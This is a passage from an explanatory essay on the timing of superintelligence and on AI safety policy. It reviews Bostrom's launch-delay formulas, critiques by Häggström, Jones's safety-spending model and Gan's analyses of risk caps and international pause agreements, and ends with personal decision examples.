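(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

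The 97% limit is far above the 30% limit in Jones's 2024 model when γ is 2 and AI halves mortality. Bostrom assumes a much longer life and, in this first calculation, values the thousandth year as much as the next one. A small chance of such a long life then justifies a large risk. If successful AI had only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise added nothing, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%.

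Bostrom accepts that few people value their lives this way. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When he gives later years less value, he recommends longer delays, but the overall pattern stays the same.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

A patient may also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The delay that gives people alive today the most years is

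*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the delays the formula gives.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
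|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting to launch AI makes sense as long as the risk falls faster than people die. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, but most of the people who die that year would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best delay is short. Waiting isn't worthwhile if the risk falls very slowly, and if it falls very fast, the launch is soon safe enough.

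Our forecaster puts the risk at about 5.8% if AI this powerful arrives. At that level of risk, the best choice in this model is to launch at once if the risk falls by 10% a year, and to wait about nine months if it halves every year.

These delays are sensitive to the assumptions. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the 8-month delay in the table to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay disappears.

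The death rate matters even more. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. His model has 2.5% of people dying each year from the start, because it spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8% for the next decade or so, the 8-month delay becomes roughly ten years. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on average life expectancy.

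In Bostrom's more detailed models, the speed of safety research changes over time. He expects researchers to learn quickly for a few weeks or months once a superintelligent system exists, because they can then examine it directly, and more slowly after that. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly and pausing before its full release, often for a few months or years.

In one version, researchers also test the finished system repeatedly, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. A system with a 10% risk is 18 times as likely to pass a test as one with a 95% risk, but only 1.1 times as likely as one with a 20% risk. The tests can therefore identify a terrible system but can't confirm that a system is good. They still improve the decision if people set conditions for a launch instead of a date.

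This advice depends on developers being able to contain the finished system while they study it, and being willing to stop just when it has become most valuable.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In a blog post, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

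The paper acknowledges that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. No launch date suits everyone, which makes consent more important. But consent also matters for a delay, since the people who would die during it haven't agreed to wait.

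Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. Even modest concern for them could justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer, they could wait about 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

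Adding up the years lived by people alive today has another strange result. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also mean the share of people who die. By his first calculation, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then be worthwhile if the survivors lived 1,400 years.

Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he doesn't endorse this viewpoint as a complete answer, but thinks it may be part of a more complex view. He also thinks that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for distant generations. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the best date also depends on important factors he left out. Häggström doubts this is enough, because he fears policymakers will take the conclusions literally. People already repeat p(doom) figures without their definitions, and they could easily quote "97%" without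 its assumptions.

Critics also question the medical gains, because people might live much longer through ordinary medical research, or through AI that is good at biology but far from superintelligent. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer delay. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but he gives no probability for it. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 1,400 years to credit to superintelligence.

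### How much to spend on safety

A government that goes ahead can still pay for safety research and testing. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks what share *s* of its output a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The best share satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value. He assumes the risk is 1% and values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of output could be worthwhile.

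His full model allows for diminishing returns to safety spending. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9%.

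Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A baseline risk of 0.1%, for example, would justify no spending. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these results.

The high figures don't seem to fit Jones's own valuation. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Annual output is $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and remove only a third of that risk. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the effect but only one year in the cost.

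If we count the cost of safety spending in all ten years and keep everything else the same, the best share of output to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and a 3.2% risk justifies spending about 3.4% of output a year. If people also value one future generation in the way Jones suggests, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% a year. The 1.8% in the first calculation also becomes the total for the decade, or 0.18% a year.

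The corrected figures still support large budgets for people who consider the risk substantial or care about their descendants, but they depend on how much safety the money buys, which nobody has measured. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows how much people will give up to reduce a danger they can see, though he doesn't claim the amount was right.

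### The 2026 calls to slow down

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about whether to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for pacing it. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Amodei thought that slower progress could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project suggested four ways to do it:

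- a temporary pause in improving the most capable systems;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (70%) and published safety research (25%);
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month.

A company that ran the maximum allowed risk of 1% a month for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

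Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk below such a cap and to delay progress by no more than a year. He uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are the project's judgements, not measurements.

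In that scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its computers for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task would take about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, though the company also needs time and computers to develop the model. If safety research were half as productive, the task would take 34 months, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises.

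The value of slowing down therefore depends on how much safety research would achieve in the extra time, which nobody has measured. The value of waiting in the two-period example depended on the tests in much the same way. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research far more productive. If he is right, a short delay could achieve a lot, but his claim needs evidence.

A pause also removes only the risk of building a more capable model, not the risk from models already in use. Gan follows Bostrom in making this distinction. A slowdown without extra safety research could even increase the total risk, because each dangerous model would be in use for longer.

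Gan finds a policy that works well in the scenario. The company first puts all its computers into safety research, and then develops its models on the original schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, that schedule takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research. One version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to be kept under this policy. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

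### If a rival keeps going

The main argument against slowing down is that another country will take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. The leader could therefore pause for several months and stay ahead. But if the rival is racing, a monthly cap on the risk the leader may take raises the world's overall chance of a catastrophe, even though it lowers the chance that the leader causes one. The cap slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up at that stage.

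A pause by both countries avoids this problem, but either might secretly continue developing AI. In Gan's model, an agreement is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. An agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner and the other has less time to respond. After two years, the time a rival needs to catch up has fallen from 12 months to less than 6.

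In the main example, the agreement becomes unworkable after about 19 months. Joint safety research with verification extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these periods. To make it last, the United States and China would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes. Gan's estimates depend on the values assumed for each country's gains, but growth in computing power would shorten the response time whatever those values are.

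Bostrom lists other ways a pause could fail. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exception for national security could move development into the military. Companies could end a long pause with far more computing power and then advance dangerously fast. Governments might also never lift the pause. He also notes that a campaign for a pause could attract money to safety research even if the campaign failed.

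Most of these objections apply more to long or poorly designed pauses than to short ones with clear conditions for ending them. The two-period example supports this distinction, because a pause has option value only if people can both learn from it and end it. Even a short pause needs safety research productive enough to make use of the time.

Governments can prepare for a pause before deciding whether to have one, by keeping records of large computing centres and developing inspection methods. These measures cost much less than stopping development, and governments can abandon them if AI proves ordinary. If AI proves dangerous, the measures would make a pause easier to agree on and enforce. Justifying a year-long halt by one country requires a higher estimate of the danger, good evidence about safety research, and a lead over other countries large enough to survive the halt.

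### Choices for a worker, an official and a voter

The same reasoning applies to personal decisions about AI. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will take most of her work. Retraining as a nurse would cost her £20,000 and save her £80,000 in lost income if that happens. Retraining is worth £4,000 to her on average (30% of £80,000, minus £20,000), so she might enrol today.

But suppose she expects to know within a year whether the work is disappearing, and retraining a year late would cost her an extra £5,000 in lost income. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × £55,000 = £16,500. She should retrain now only if she puts the chance above 80%. While she waits, she can take a short course in checking machine translations, which is likely to be useful whether AI takes most of her work or only some of it. However, if the nursing school is about to close its last evening programme,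 she will lose the option by waiting.

A council official choosing a program to process benefit claims has similar choices. The official could try it in one office first and keep experienced staff who can process claims by hand. Suppose a bad ten-year contract would cost the council £2 million, and a £50,000 clause would let it leave early and avoid that loss. The clause is worth buying if the chance of a bad result is above 2.5%. Refusing to use AI would also avoid the loss, but the council would give up, say, £1 million in savings if the program works. Refusing would make sense only if the chance of a bad result were above 33%, or above 95% if the council could buy the clause instead.

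Officials may also wonder whether to leave most long-term problems for later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that, for now, people only need to work on giving superintelligence the right goals, because it can then help solve the other problems. This is a good reason to postpone problems that can safely wait. It doesn't apply to decisions people will make before superintelligence exists, such as who will control it, and it fails if superintelligence never arrives.

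A single vote rarely changes a policy, so voters can mostly judge a policy by what it would do if it passed. A law that requires companies to report incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, and it produces evidence that could change people's minds. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 10% can both support it. Supporting a permanent ban on advanced AI requires a much higher estimate of the danger, and good reason to think other countries would obey the ban. Supporting a law that prevented governments from regulating AI for ten years would require similar confidence that AI is safe.

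People should be especially careful about personal decisions they can't undo. Some stop saving for retirement because they expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. Even someone who sees a 30% chance of either happening before they retire has, by their own estimate, a 70% chance of needing the money.
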